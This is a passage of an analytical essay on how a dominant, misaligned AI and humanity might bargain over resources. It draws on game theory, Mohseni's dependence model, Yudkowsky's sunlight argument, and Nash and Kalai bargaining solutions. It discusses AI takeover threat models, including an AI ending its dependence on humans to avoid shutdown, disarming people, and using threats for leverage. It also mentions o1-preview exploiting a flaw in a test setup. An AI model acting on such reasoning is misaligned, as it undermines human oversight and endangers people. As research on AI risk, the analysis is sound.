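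| Independence (θ) | Damage humans can do (γ) | Most the AI will concede (1 − θ + γ) | Enough to restore the pre-AI position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.15 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.11 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | No |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | Yes |

In the third row humans would get at most half of what they need, and their welfare would be 0.39, against 0.63 before AI. In the last two rows the AI needs nothing from humans, and they keep their old position only if x_h is below γ, which here means they could destroy more than a tenth of what the AI produces. Mohseni doesn't count that last arrangement as mutually beneficial, since the AI would do better if there were no humans. The AI would also have a standing reason to find a way to disarm them.

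These limits are the most that humans could get. How much they do get depends on bargaining power, which in Mohseni's model covers advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, humans get either the minimum share x̄ that keeps them working or what they would have if talks failed, whichever is better for them. For example, if failed talks would halve their pre-AI welfare of 0.63 to 0.32, and x̄ = 0.05, they get 0.39. This is well below their pre-AI welfare, even if the AI can produce nothing without them. The result is essentially the "rule" row of the table, because the AI provides humans' upkeep and keeps the rest.

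When Mohseni ran the model on 16,384 combinations of input values, the condition for a mutually beneficial deal held in 62.3 per cent of them, but humans ended up better off than before, without the AI caring about them, in only 36.8 per cent. The AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. He warns that these percentages depend on the ranges he chose and aren't probabilities, but they do show that the AI can need humans without humans ending up better off.

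Being needed helps only people whom the AI can't replace with other people. If several identical groups can each supply what the AI wants, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5 per cent of the population controls the chips and their supply chain. It stays above its pre-AI position until θ reaches 0.92, while everybody else falls below theirs much earlier unless the AI cares about them. The gap comes from his assumption that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. That assumption is plausible, since governments that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend, as he notes, to be less accountable to them.

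### Horses and mitochondria

Very unequal partners sometimes stay together for a long time. Mitochondria, which supply most complex cells with energy, descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells well over a billion years ago. Mohseni gives two reasons why such relationships survive, and neither is very comforting.

The stronger partner may still need what the weaker one does, but the weaker one can disappear once that need ends. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way of doing their job. The United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles had replaced them. Horses are the closest match to the last column of the table, because their numbers fell without a war. Their owners stopped paying for upkeep that no longer earned anything.

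The other reason is that the stronger partner may control how the weaker one reproduces. Most mitochondrial genes have moved to the cell's nucleus, which gives the host control, and humans manage the breeding of domesticated animals. The weaker partner then survives on the stronger one's terms. If AI kept humans on similar terms, that would hardly be a successful partnership, though it would be better than extinction.

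Unlike horses, humans can own land, threaten others and make offers, at least for now. But ownership helps only while somebody will enforce it, and the model already counts threats in γ. Horses also didn't vanish. People still keep them because they enjoy riding and racing, but this is a kind of care, which Mohseni sets aside to see what exchange can do by itself.

The comparisons persuade only if AI will follow the same path. Mohseni openly assumes that as AI grows more capable, it will need people less, humans will be able to do it proportionately less damage, its bargaining power will grow, and humans will lose more if bargaining fails. The model does not prove any of these assumptions. The first is the most important, and he notes that it could fail if the economy keeps producing new tasks for humans. The model also treats dependence crudely, because the AI's productivity jumps from θ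 to full strength as soon as humans get x̄. In practice, the AI would probably stop needing one kind of worker at a time, so some people would lose their leverage long before others.

### What trade can still do

Salib and Goldstein put more hope in trade. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts and own property, so that humans and AIs can trade repeatedly to the benefit of both. Without such rights, an AI has no assurance that humans will pay what they promise, and a profitable exchange may never begin. In the invented example, trade in the second column would then yield 0 instead of 3, and the stronger side would do no better by trading than by removing people or ruling them, either of which yields 2. Enforceable contracts would make peace the best choice.

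In the other two columns, rights for AIs are not enough on their own. If forced labour is valuable enough, an AI still gains more by ruling humans than by trading with them, so those rights would have to come with strong protection for humans. If labour is worthless, contracts don't help, because humans have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept something like this, which is why they leave the most capable systems out of their argument. Mohseni adds that laws could still protect humans who had lost their leverage, but the enforcer would then be another AI or a constraint inside the AI itself. So the case for rights is strongest as a way to get through the period when the two sides need each other.

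Economists have a well-known reason to think that this period might never end. Under the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an hour of computing can either do ten hours of a bookkeeper's work or produce research worth $50. If a person does the bookkeeping, the hour of computing is free for research. The person's work is therefore worth up to $50, or $5 an hour, even though the AI is better at bookkeeping. The economics writer Noah Smith argued on these grounds in 2024 that most people might keep well-paid jobs, because the amount of AI is limited.

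The argument is sound, but it guarantees only that human work is worth something. The $5 depends on how valuable the computing is in its next best use. If computing became so plentiful that an extra hour of it was worth only $1, the bookkeeper's hour would be worth at most 10 cents. The economist Pascual Restrepo finds the same limit on wages in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), a study of an economy in which AI can do all work. Wages there fall to the cost of the computing that would replace the worker. They could stay high while computing is scarce, but growth in computing pushes them down.

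A wage also has to be compared with what the worker uses up. Smith notes an exception to his own argument. If energy can be turned into computing, an AI could gain by starving people to run more AI. If a bookkeeper's work saves 10 cents' worth of computing, but the energy and land used for his food and housing could run a dollar's worth, he is a net cost to an AI that doesn't care about him. Mohseni makes the same point formally. Comparative advantage means that θ is below 1, but humans keep their old standard of living through trade only if what they add, 1 − θ, is larger than the share they need, x_h. At θ = 0.95 and x_h = 0.1, people add 0.05, which is half of what they need.

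### How much AI depends on people now

In late 2026, θ is still close to 0 over any period longer than a few years. People mine the metals, make the chips, build the data centers, run the power stations and repair what breaks. AI systems do a growing part of the software work, but they would stop for good once the existing hardware wore out or the power failed. Over a few days θ is much higher, because machines that are already running need little attention, but an AI that planned to do without people would care about the longer period.

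Mohseni thinks this dependence would end if AI could do all the work humans do and robots could run the whole supply chain for computing. Software alone wouldn't be enough. He therefore recommends tracking both how capable AI systems are and how much of the labour, chips and power they use still requires people. This seems right, since in his model, whether a trade can leave both sides better off depends on the AI's independence, not its capability.

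Today's dependence gives leverage mainly to a small number of people. An AI needs the particular firms and engineers who can make advanced chips far more than it needs any particular accountant or driver. Most people's leverage is indirect and comes through governments that can tell those firms what to do. If the governments were captured, or stopped answering to voters, most of humanity could be in the last column of the table while the AI still relied heavily on a few thousand specialists.

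θ is also something an AI could try to change. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that an AI bent on preserving itself might find it rational to end its dependence on humans altogether, because anyone it depends on can shut it down. The same paper compares this with a predator, which can't afford to hunt its prey to extinction because it needs the prey to live. Predators can't decide to need their prey less. An AI could, by building robots and power plants of its own, and it would have a reason to do so even if trade with humans was going well.

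## Whether a small share would be granted, and would be enough

Even if human work becomes worth little to a dominant AI, people may hope that it will leave them a small share because it will have so much. That share would help them only if the AI actually gave it up and they could live well on it. A thousandth of an economy spread across many galaxies would make everyone alive today extremely rich. But people would need land and food in the first few years of the AI's dominance, when there would be far less to divide.

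### How the AI's goals affect what it will accept

The weaker side, B, can get at most 1 − p + c_A if the stronger side, A, values resources linearly, meaning that the last hundredth of the prize is worth as much to A as the first. With p = 0.9 and no conflict cost, fighting is worth 0.9 to A, so B can get at most 0.1.

Suppose instead that A values a share x at √x. Half the prize is then worth about 0.71 to A, so the first half matters to it much more than the second. Fighting is still worth 0.9 × √1 = 0.9, but so is a certain share of 0.81, because √0.81 = 0.9. A will therefore settle for anything above 0.81, and B can get up to 0.19. A is risk-averse, meaning it prefers a certain amount to a gamble with the same average.

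Moderate risk aversion in A helps B less as A becomes more likely to win. If A's value is the square root of its share, the most B can get is 1 − p², which is about 0.02 when p is 0.99 and 0.002 when p is 0.999. That is only about twice what A would concede if its value were linear in its share. For B to get 5 per cent when p is 0.999, A would need a much more sharply curved value function of the same family, under which owning 1 per cent of everything was 91 per cent as good as owning it all.

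Human caution lowers the smallest share people would accept, but it doesn't raise the largest share the AI would grant. If people also have square-root value, a 0.1 chance of winning everything is worth the same to them as a certain share of 0.01, so they would accept 0.01 where risk-neutral people would demand at least 0.10.

A finite amount of resources can fully achieve a satiable goal, while more resources always further an insatiable one. Suppose that half of the prize would fully achieve A's goal, and that A's value rises in proportion to its share up to that point. A guaranteed share of 0.45 is then worth 0.9 to A, the same as fighting with p = 0.9, so B can get up to 0.55. The table gives B's maximum share for each kind of goal when fighting costs nothing.

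| A's chance of winning | Linear value | Square-root value | Satisfied by half the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.505 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.5005 |

When A is almost certain to win, B keeps a large share only in the last column. The ceiling on B's share there never falls below half, because A has no use for more than half, except perhaps to stop people from building a rival.

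*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* applies the same distinction with the roles reversed. Humans are still in charge, and they promise to pay an AI later if it doesn't help other AIs to seize power. The proposal mentions AIs that $1 trillion might satisfy completely. An AI cooperates if

U(payment) × P(humans win) > [U(takeover) − U(payment)] × P(its defection makes humans lose)

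where U is the value of an outcome to the AI. Suppose that a takeover is worth 1 to the AI, that humans win with probability 0.9, and that the AI's defection would change the result with probability 0.01. If the payment satisfies the AI completely, the left side is 0.9 and the right side is 0, so it cooperates. A linear AI that expects a thousandth of everything gets 0.0009 on the left and about 0.01 on the right, so it defects. It would cooperate only for more than about 1.1 per cent of everything. Both results assume that the AI believes the promise.

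### The argument from a vast future

With enough growth, even an insatiable AI could provide a given standard of living with a small share of its wealth. In a comment under *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, a post about whether people could still earn a living beside very capable AI, one reader points out that a 10 per cent tax on an economy a hundred times the size of today's would raise ten times everything the world now produces. The reader adds that two of the recent "world's richest" men have given away most of their wealth, and that one such gift in a fully automated economy could probably support everybody.

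*Agenda*, an essay that proposes ways for people to trade with misaligned AIs, describes a hypothetical AI that puts its chance of taking over at 99.9 per cent. To avoid the small risk of defeat, the AI offers to leave humans 0.1 per cent of the reachable universe and take the rest. According to the essay, anyone who received such an offer would already have failed catastrophically at alignment, but 0.1 per cent would still be far better than a fight that humans would almost certainly lose.

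A thousandth of the reachable universe would be millions of galaxies, and it is the most that an AI that values resources linearly would concede at those odds if fighting wasted no resources. People who value resources by their square root would accept a millionth, so an AI that bargained well could offer much less than the one in the essay.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), responds to people who want faster AI development and say that superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any human, will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. To leave a gap for Earth, it would have to give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion. The same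 fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who wants it. Even if he gave $77 to causes at random, he would run out of money before funding three billion of them, and there are far more possible causes than that.

This is a good answer to the claim that size is enough, but present-day hunger is stronger evidence for the same point than Arnault. *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* notes that about a billion people in Africa cannot afford a healthy diet, although the world is rich enough to provide one. Most of the people who could pay for it care at least a little about the hungry, while Yudkowsky's AI doesn't care about humans at all.

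Yudkowsky's argument also requires an AI that wants more sunlight however much it already has. He gives several reasons to expect one:

- A company whose AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody would call it a failure and build another.
- Training an AI on harder problems makes it more tenacious. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1-preview had to break into a program that had failed to start. It found a flaw in the test setup, started a new copy of the program and made it print the secret it was supposed to steal.
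- An AI with modest goals might build a more ambitious successor, because that would also achieve them.
- If training gives an AI a hundred different goals, probably at least one of them is insatiable.

In the o1-preview case, the model persisted at a task it had been given, which is different from wanting more after finishing it. The first reason is better because it does not depend on what any particular AI wants. If many companies keep building ambitious systems, a modest one protects people only if it gets far enough ahead to stop the others.

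The last reason shows less than it seems to, because one insatiable goal among many is enough to make an AI take what is free but does not make it bargain like a linear one. Suppose an AI needs only 1 per cent of the prize for nine-tenths of what it cares about, while the other tenth grows in proportion to its share. It would take any undefended sunlight, since more always helps a little. But with p at 0.9 it would accept about 1 per cent of the prize to avoid a fight, because fighting puts the nine-tenths at risk. It would hold out for 90 per cent if p were 0.99, and for 99 per cent if p were 0.999.

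### Care and leverage

A dominant AI might grant people a small share because it cares about them or because it wants to avoid a fight. *Agenda* separates these motives in discussing why humans might share resources with AIs. People who share out of care do so on terms they think are right, while the terms of a strategic deal depend on what each side could do without a deal. The same is true when the AI is the stronger party.

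Yudkowsky's essay rules out neither motive. Arnault's wealth would not lead him to give a stranger $77, but he might well pay that much to someone who could credibly threaten to cost him $100. Under the formula for the ceiling, an AI would give up Earth's sunlight if war carried a chance of defeat, or a proportional loss, greater than one in 2.2 billion. The resources needed to monitor the deal would have to be subtracted first.

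Some people replied to Yudkowsky on Twitter that superintelligences would love humans as parents love their children. He objects that this is a new argument, which needs its own defence, and that it makes the size of the solar system irrelevant. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would sustain everyone alive, and an AI that wanted to do this would need only a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

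Yudkowsky is right that an AI that cared strongly about people would not need a large solar system to spare them, but size matters if the AI cares only slightly. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued in online debates that an AI might care a tiny amount about existing people, and that this could be enough because sparing them would take so little of its resources. An AI that valued human survival at a millionth of everything else it could achieve would not give up 4 per cent of its resources to preserve it, but would give up one part in 2.2 billion. The vast future therefore makes survival more likely if there is a reasonable chance that the AI cares slightly, but makes no difference if it doesn't care at all.

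The two motives could also lead to quite different lives for people. Threats would have to cover every group that hoped to keep something, whereas care could reach people with no power at all. Likewise, in Mohseni's model, an AI whose concern exceeds a certain level leaves people well off whatever their leverage. But slight care takes few resources to satisfy. An AI that wanted humans to exist, but had no particular wish for them to be free or numerous, could keep a few thousand on a small island.

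### What people would need in the early years

In a reply to Barnett, Charles Dillon, a quantitative trader who writes about the economics of AI, is willing to suppose that a misaligned AI would probably negotiate, but he doubts that the terms would be good for humans. Barnett had suggested that people might still be well off with a tiny share. Dillon objects that they would need far more than 0.01 per cent of the resources available today.

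Dillon's main example is land. Bangladesh, the most crowded of the large countries, has about 1,300 people per square kilometre. At that density, 8.2 billion people would need about 6.3 million square kilometres, or about 4 per cent of the world's land. Dillon says over 5 per cent, which is about right if he counted only habitable land. Dividing 0.01 per cent of all land equally would give each person less than 2 square metres. At Bangladesh's density, that land would hold about 19 million people.

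Even 4 per cent is closer to a minimum than a comfortable allowance. Dillon cites figures showing that farming takes up 34 per cent of all land, and he thinks it would take many years to reduce this much. People also need metals, fuel and building materials, and they use almost everything they extract. Yudkowsky's 800 gigawatts covers only the energy human bodies burn, and the world uses about 25 times as much in fuel and electricity. Dillon adds that more than 6.5 billion people live on less than $30 a day, so a deal that only preserved today's living standards would leave most of humanity poor by Western standards.

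Dillon also argues that early resources matter most to an AI that wants to spread across the universe, because the universe is expanding and every delay puts some of it permanently out of reach. The AI also could not quickly get what it needed from somewhere else. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, and that the next star is about 4.25 light-years away. The essay treats the Sun as raw material for computers. If an AI used it that way, leaving a gap in its collectors would not help, and the AI would have to supply people with light.

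Suppose the AI could otherwise take everything on Earth at once, and that its resources then double at a steady rate. If people keep a share h at first, the AI starts with 1 − h. This delays it by log₂(1/(1 − h)) doublings, the time it needs to reach what it would otherwise have started with. The table treats a share of land as the same share of all resources, which is crude.

| What people keep at first | Share (h) | Delay if resources double every year | Delay if they double every ten years |
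|---|---|---|---|
| Land for everyone at Bangladesh's density | 4% | 3 weeks | 7 months |
| As much land as is farmed today | 34% | 7 months | 6 years |
| Nine-tenths of everything | 90% | 3.3 years | 33 years |

If war would only delay the AI, these are also the delays that people would have to be able to threaten. To keep 4 per cent when the AI's resources double every year, they would need to set it back by more than three weeks. Dillon doubts they could. He thinks an AI could kill most people with little loss to itself, and that people might not destroy enough even if they used every nuclear weapon on Earth. He may be right about an AI with its own robots and machines spread over many sites. But an AI that still needed people to make its chips, and could not wait until it had robots, would have good reason to accept any of the shares in the table.

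The expansion of the universe gives a dominant AI only a weak reason to hurry. A signal sent now could eventually reach places that are about 16 billion light-years away today, and each year of waiting shortens that distance by roughly one light-year. A year's delay loses about one five-billionth of the reachable volume. An AI that wanted only to fill as much of the universe as possible would lose less than one hundred-millionth of that volume by leaving people nine-tenths of the Earth for 33 years. If attacking them carried a one-in-a-million chance of defeat, the AI would do better to wait.

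However, if there were a one-in-a-million chance that people would use those years to build a rival able to defeat the AI, waiting would be no safer than attacking. A patient AI would therefore care more about limiting what people could build than about how much they owned. People might accept such limits and give up any claim to distant galaxies in return for enough land and materials now.

An impatient AI would want the opposite exchange. If it expected competition from another AI within a few years, it would need Earth's land and power stations immediately and might promise people a share later in return, perhaps an enormous one. That share would not help anyone who starved before receiving it.

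## What happens if no deal is reached: existing holdings or the result of a fight

A bargaining range can contain many deals, some much better for the weaker side than others. In the running example, A, the stronger side, wins a fight with probability 0.9, and fighting costs A 0.05 and B 0.08, so a deal could give B anything from 0.02 to 0.15. Theories that select one deal usually start from the disagreement point, the pair of payoffs the sides receive if they fail to agree. The range from 0.02 to 0.15 assumes that failure means war. If both sides instead kept what they had, the same theories would select a very different deal.

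### Nash's solution

The mathematician John Nash worked out the standard theory as an undergraduate, for a course in international economics, according to Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two rational people with equal bargaining skill who know each other's preferences. He looked for an agreement that meets four conditions:

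- No other agreement would be better for both sides.
- The scale on which we measure each side's satisfaction makes no difference.
- Removing options that the sides would not have chosen leaves the agreement unchanged.
- If the two sides are in identical positions, they gain equally.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four. The sides choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point:

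(A's payoff − A's disagreement payoff) × (B's payoff − B's disagreement payoff)

With war as the fallback, the disagreement payoffs are 0.85 and 0.02. The product (x − 0.85) × (0.98 − x) is largest when A's share x is 0.915. Each side then gains 0.065, which is half of the 0.13 they save by not fighting, and B gets 0.085. When both sides value resources linearly, the general result is

B's share = 1 − p + (c_A − c_B) / 2

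unless this is negative, in which case B gets nothing. B's own losses from fighting did not affect the most it could get, but they do lower this share. If fighting cost B 0.25 instead of 0.08, Nash's solution would leave it with nothing, even though A would still have conceded up to 0.15 to avoid a war. People facing extinction would be in this position unless they could do comparable damage to the AI.

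Assuming equal bargaining skill also favors B. Later versions of the theory give each side a weight for its bargaining power. If A had nine-tenths of the bargaining power, B would get only a tenth of the saving and end up with 0.033.

Now suppose A holds 0.3 and B holds 0.7, and both keep their holdings if the talks fail. Redividing a fixed prize can only help one side at the other's expense, so they have no gain to share, and B keeps its 0.7. If a deal also let them trade, and trade raised the total to 1.2, they would split the extra 0.2 equally.

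| What happens without a deal | B's payoff when the total is 1 | B's payoff when a deal raises the total to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| War | 0.085 | 0.185 |
| Both sides keep their holdings | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The choice of fallback matters far more here than the gains from trade do.

Nash could treat existing holdings as the fallback in 1950 because he assumed that neither person could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. In his example, Bill and Jack barter possessions that are worth 12 to Bill and 6 to Jack, respectively. Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, which leaves Bill with 24 and Jack with 11. But if Bill could take everything without loss, his fallback would be 34 and Jack's would be 0. No agreement could give Bill more than that, so Nash's solution would leave Jack with nothing.

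Economists often call the disagreement point the "status quo", as Roth (1977) does in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*. The term is harmless when nobody can use force, but when one side can, it obscures whether the status quo would last if bargaining broke down.

The no-interaction baseline, which is what a side would have if the other had never existed, differs from both fallbacks. For humans, it is roughly the world before AI, which Mohseni uses to judge whether they have gained. Suppose people would have had 0.6 without AI, and AI has since helped them reach 0.7. A deal that gave them 0.65 would leave them better off than if nobody had built AI, but worse off than before the talks. Philosophers use baselines like this to judge whether a deal is fair or coercive. A bargaining model has to use what would actually happen if the talks failed, and people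 can't bring back the world before AI by walking out.

### Threats that would hurt the side making them

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash extended his theory to situations where threats matter. Each side first chooses a threat, which is what it will do if the talks fail. The two threats together determine the disagreement point, called the threat point, and the sides divide the gains over that point by the 1950 rule. Each side therefore chooses its threat for its effect on the deal. In the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues held to mark Nash's Nobel prize, John Harsanyi, who shared the prize, explained that players in such games can make irrevocable threats.

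Suppose again that A holds 0.3 and B holds 0.7, and ignore war for now. A can threaten a blockade that would cost A 0.05 and B 0.40. B can threaten sabotage that would cost B 0.05 and A 0.15. Each side would do worse by carrying out its threat than by doing nothing. The table shows the deal that Nash's theory gives for each pair of plans.

| Plans if the talks fail | A without a deal | B without a deal | A in the deal | B in the deal |
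|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side acts | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Only A blockades | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| Only B sabotages | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Both act | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.425 | 0.575 |

Each side gets a better deal by making its threat, whatever the other does, so A threatens the blockade and B threatens sabotage. This puts them in the last row, where B loses 0.125 even though the blockade never happens. When both sides value resources linearly, the gain from making a threat is half the difference between the harm it would do to the other side and the harm it would do to the side making it. A side can therefore gain from a threat that would hurt it to carry out, as long as the other side would be hurt more.

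War works the same way when the existing division is already inside the bargaining range. If A holds 0.9 and B holds 0.1, neither wants a war, but a binding threat of war still raises A's share to 0.915. If A holds 0.95 instead, B gains from threatening war, because a war would cost A 0.10 and B only 0.03, and the deal again gives A 0.915 and B 0.085. With binding threats, the initial division doesn't affect the deal.

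Such a threat is hard to make binding. Once the talks have failed, A can only lose by going ahead with the blockade, so B may refuse to give in. Threats of this kind are usually left out of models in which the sides take turns making offers. A dominant AI might be able to bind itself more easily than a government can, for instance by handing the decision to a program that B could inspect. But if A holds only 0.3, it doesn't need to bind itself to fight, because war would raise its payoff to 0.85 and B should believe the threat.

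### Boundaries that protect a fallback

Existing holdings can serve as a fallback only if something stops the stronger side from taking them once the talks end. Andrew Critch (2022) argues in *«Boundaries», Part 1* that game theory has neglected this condition. Nash's bargaining solution and its main rivals need a fixed disagreement point, the outcome if talks fail, but that outcome can depend on what people do during the negotiation. For example, someone who makes an unacceptable threat in a business meeting may be arrested instead of going home. Most people can walk away from an argument because they have a home that other people respect.

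Critch proposes that boundaries should determine the disagreement point. He defines a boundary as whatever separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, skin, a fence, a firewall or a national border. A party with a physically strong boundary can withdraw behind it and use its own resources. If the boundary is weak, a social convention may protect it. If no convention does, Critch asks whether the sides would have promised, before knowing how strong each would be, to respect each other's boundaries.

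This explains well why existing holdings are the natural fallback in ordinary life. It also distinguishes refusing to trade, which leaves the other side's boundary intact, from threatening to cross it. If both sides respected boundaries, A could refuse to sell to B but could not blockade it, and B would keep its 0.7.

It is much harder to say what protects existing holdings as the fallback when A can break any boundary. If A can break a wall, the wall only adds to A's conflict cost. If breaking into B's territory raised that cost by 0.05, Nash's solution with war as the fallback would give B 0.11 instead of 0.085. For B to keep 0.7, war would have to be no better for A than the 0.3 it already holds, which means A's conflict cost would have to rise from 0.05 to 0.60. Human borders and firewalls are unlikely to impose losses that large on an AI that could beat everyone.

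Conventions have a similar problem. They protect a weak person's house because stronger people and institutions will punish a burglar. A dominant AI would very probably defeat all the potential punishers together, so the convention would last only if the AI had its own reason to keep it. It might want other AIs to respect its property, or value the rule itself. Critch thinks that whether AI causes human extinction depends very much on whether the boundaries around human bodies, territory and cyberspace hold. His proposal identifies the fallback the AI ought to respect, or would respect if it accepted the norm, but cannot by itself give the AI a motive to respect it.

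In a comment under Critch's essay, Vladimir Nesov suggests that each time a boundary failed, the sides might bargain again over a tighter one. People who had lost control of the economy might still bargain over land, and people who had lost their land might bargain over their own bodies. Repeated bargaining is more realistic than a single choice between peace and total war. But the weaker side would enter each new round with a worse fallback, and a dominant AI could keep going as long as it gained more than it lost by breaking the next boundary.

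### Making threats count for less

If threats will shape the deal anyway, the sides can at least calculate the threats' effect in advance and avoid the damage of carrying them out. The computer scientist Adam Kalai and the game theorist Ehud Kalai offer a way to do this in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011). In their example, two hot-dog vendors must each choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1. If they choose the same place, they share the customers equally.

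Without an agreement, both vendors go to the beach, where the first earns $300 and the second $100. They would earn the most together, $680, if the first went to the beach and the second to the airport. Kalai and Kalai divide the game into a cooperative part, where each vendor gets half of their combined earnings, and a competitive part, where one vendor gains half of the difference between their earnings and the other loses the same amount. The cooperative part gives each vendor $340. In the competitive part, both go to the beach, so the first vendor gains $100 and the second loses $100. The totals are $440 and $240. To reach them, the first vendor earns $600 at the beach and pays $160 to the second, who earns $80 at the airport.

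They call the result the coco value, short for cooperative-competitive. When people can make side payments and value money linearly, it coincides with Nash's 1953 solution and the other main solutions of this kind. The sides therefore avoid the losses from carrying out threats, but threats are no less profitable. In the blockade game the coco value gives B 0.575, the same as in the table, and with war as the fallback it gives B 0.085. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017), whose solution matches the coco value for two players, takes as an axiom that everyone gets the same amount if no group has an effective threat. In such a theory past ownership doesn't count in itself, so B's 0.7 matters only if B could keep it when the talks failed.

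To use the coco value, a dominant party would have to accept binding agreements and side payments, and to treat B's threats as seriously as its own. It might refuse if it doubted that B would carry them out. Otherwise the rule suits it well, because the competitive part is what *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) describes as a transfer from the strategically weaker player to the stronger one. The rule also assumes that value is linear, which may not hold when the stakes are very large. In comments on Critch's essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that superintelligences dividing the universe would not value resources linearly, while the researcher John Wentworth guessed that the coco value could be extended to such cases.

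*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, part of a LessWrong series on bargaining by the pseudonymous author Diffractor, raises the more serious problem that the coco value gives everyone an incentive to invent nastier ways of hurting other people. If you discover something that costs you nothing to do and that I would pay $1,000 to avoid, you can demand $500 from me for not doing it. An AI that was better than humans at inventing weapons could raise its share this way without ever using one.

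Diffractor traces the problem to one of the axioms behind the coco value, which holds that having more options never makes a player worse off. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If your car never had a steering wheel, through no fault of your own, a sensible opponent will swerve. If you do have one, your opponent can reasonably demand that you swerve some of the time, so having the option to swerve can leave you worse off. I might pay to avoid harm from somebody who can't help causing it, but it doesn't follow that I should pay somebody who could stop.

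Diffractor's tentative remedy is a fallback in which each side's plan is the best one for itself, given the other side's plan. The sides may coordinate through a shared random signal, such as a coin toss that both can see, and they split any gains over the fallback equally. Neither A nor B would choose blockade or sabotage for its own sake, so the fallback in that game would be 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, and B would keep everything it had. Diffractor admits that there are usually many such fallbacks and no obvious way to choose among them. One commenter objects that a driver in a game of chicken can decide in advance to go straight, so the threats Diffractor wants to exclude may be credible. The series later introduced another solution meant to resist threats, the ROSE value.

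A rule that ignores only threats the maker would regret carrying out would stop A from using the blockade, but not from using war when A holds 0.3. War would then be A's best plan, so B would be back to 0.085. The rule protects B's holdings only if they are already small enough for A to prefer peace. If B held 0.1, for example, it would keep 0.1 rather than fall to 0.085.

Such a rule could even hurt the weaker side. When A is nearly certain to win, B's main leverage is the threat of scorched earth, which B would often regret carrying out. Discounting such threats would remove most of that leverage. A dominant AI might therefore readily accept the rule, but people with nothing else to bargain with should hesitate to.

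### Norms against threats and the cost of arming

Each side uses up resources strengthening its threats, even if nobody carries them out. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) studies whether a norm against threats could reduce this waste. In its model, two sides dispute some land. Each side first divides its workforce between making guns and producing goods. They then divide the land peacefully by a rule that both knew from the start. More guns give a side a better chance of winning a war, so a rule that depends heavily on what each would get in a war encourages both to arm.

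In one model, two sides arm and then bargain over land under one of three rules. Under "split the surplus", both sides gain the same amount over what they would get in a war. Under "equal sacrifice", both give up the same amount from the best deal they could hope for. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule falls in between, because each side moves the same proportion of the way from its war payoff to its best deal. If the two sides are identical, each gets half of the land under any of the rules. But they make the most guns under split the surplus and the fewest under equal sacrifice, so equal sacrifice leaves both better off. On this view, diplomats who condemn threats while their countries keep armies may be doing something useful by helping to maintain a norm that limits arming.

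The rules give different results when extra land is worth less to a side that already has a lot. In the running example, where value is linear, all three rules give B 0.085. If both sides value a share at its square root and fighting costs nothing, B's share can lie anywhere between 0.01 and 0.19.

| Rule | B's share |
|---|---|
| Split the surplus | 0.034 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.087 |
| Equal sacrifice | 0.137 |

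Equal sacrifice gives B four times as much as splitting the surplus does. A would have to give up about a tenth of the prize to follow the norm, which it would do willingly only if it saved more than that on weapons. A state in an arms race with an equal might well save that much. A dominant AI probably would not, since it could already win with a small part of its resources.

The economists' own results also suggest this. Their proof covers identical sides, and in simulations with unequal sides they found that there may be no rule that is best for both. Equal sacrifice lost its advantage only when the inequality was substantial, but a dominant AI and humanity would be extremely unequal. The norm is more promising between several AIs of similar strength, which might otherwise waste a great deal on arming against each other. Humans might benefit if those AIs applied the same norm to everyone,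 though nothing in the model would make them do so.

Trade also affects how well these norms work. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* adds gains from trade to the model and reports that when the gains are large, at least one of the rules can support peace with no arming. Nash's rule always leads to some arming, and every rule in the comparison does when the gains are small enough. A norm against threats is therefore likely to be easiest to establish while AI still needs human work, and to weaken as that need disappears.

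### Agreements that follow the course of the conflict

In Nash's theory, power determines the fallback, or disagreement point, but the two sides then divide the gains from peace equally. In Esteban and Sákovics's *A Theory of Agreements in the Shadow of Conflict*, power affects both the fallback and the division of the gains. Their theory starts from a function that gives a disagreement point for any set of possible outcomes, so it covers conflicts over part of the prize as well as all of it. Their solution can be seen as the end of a long series of partial agreements, each reflecting the sides' relative power in the conflict that would follow if they failed to agree.

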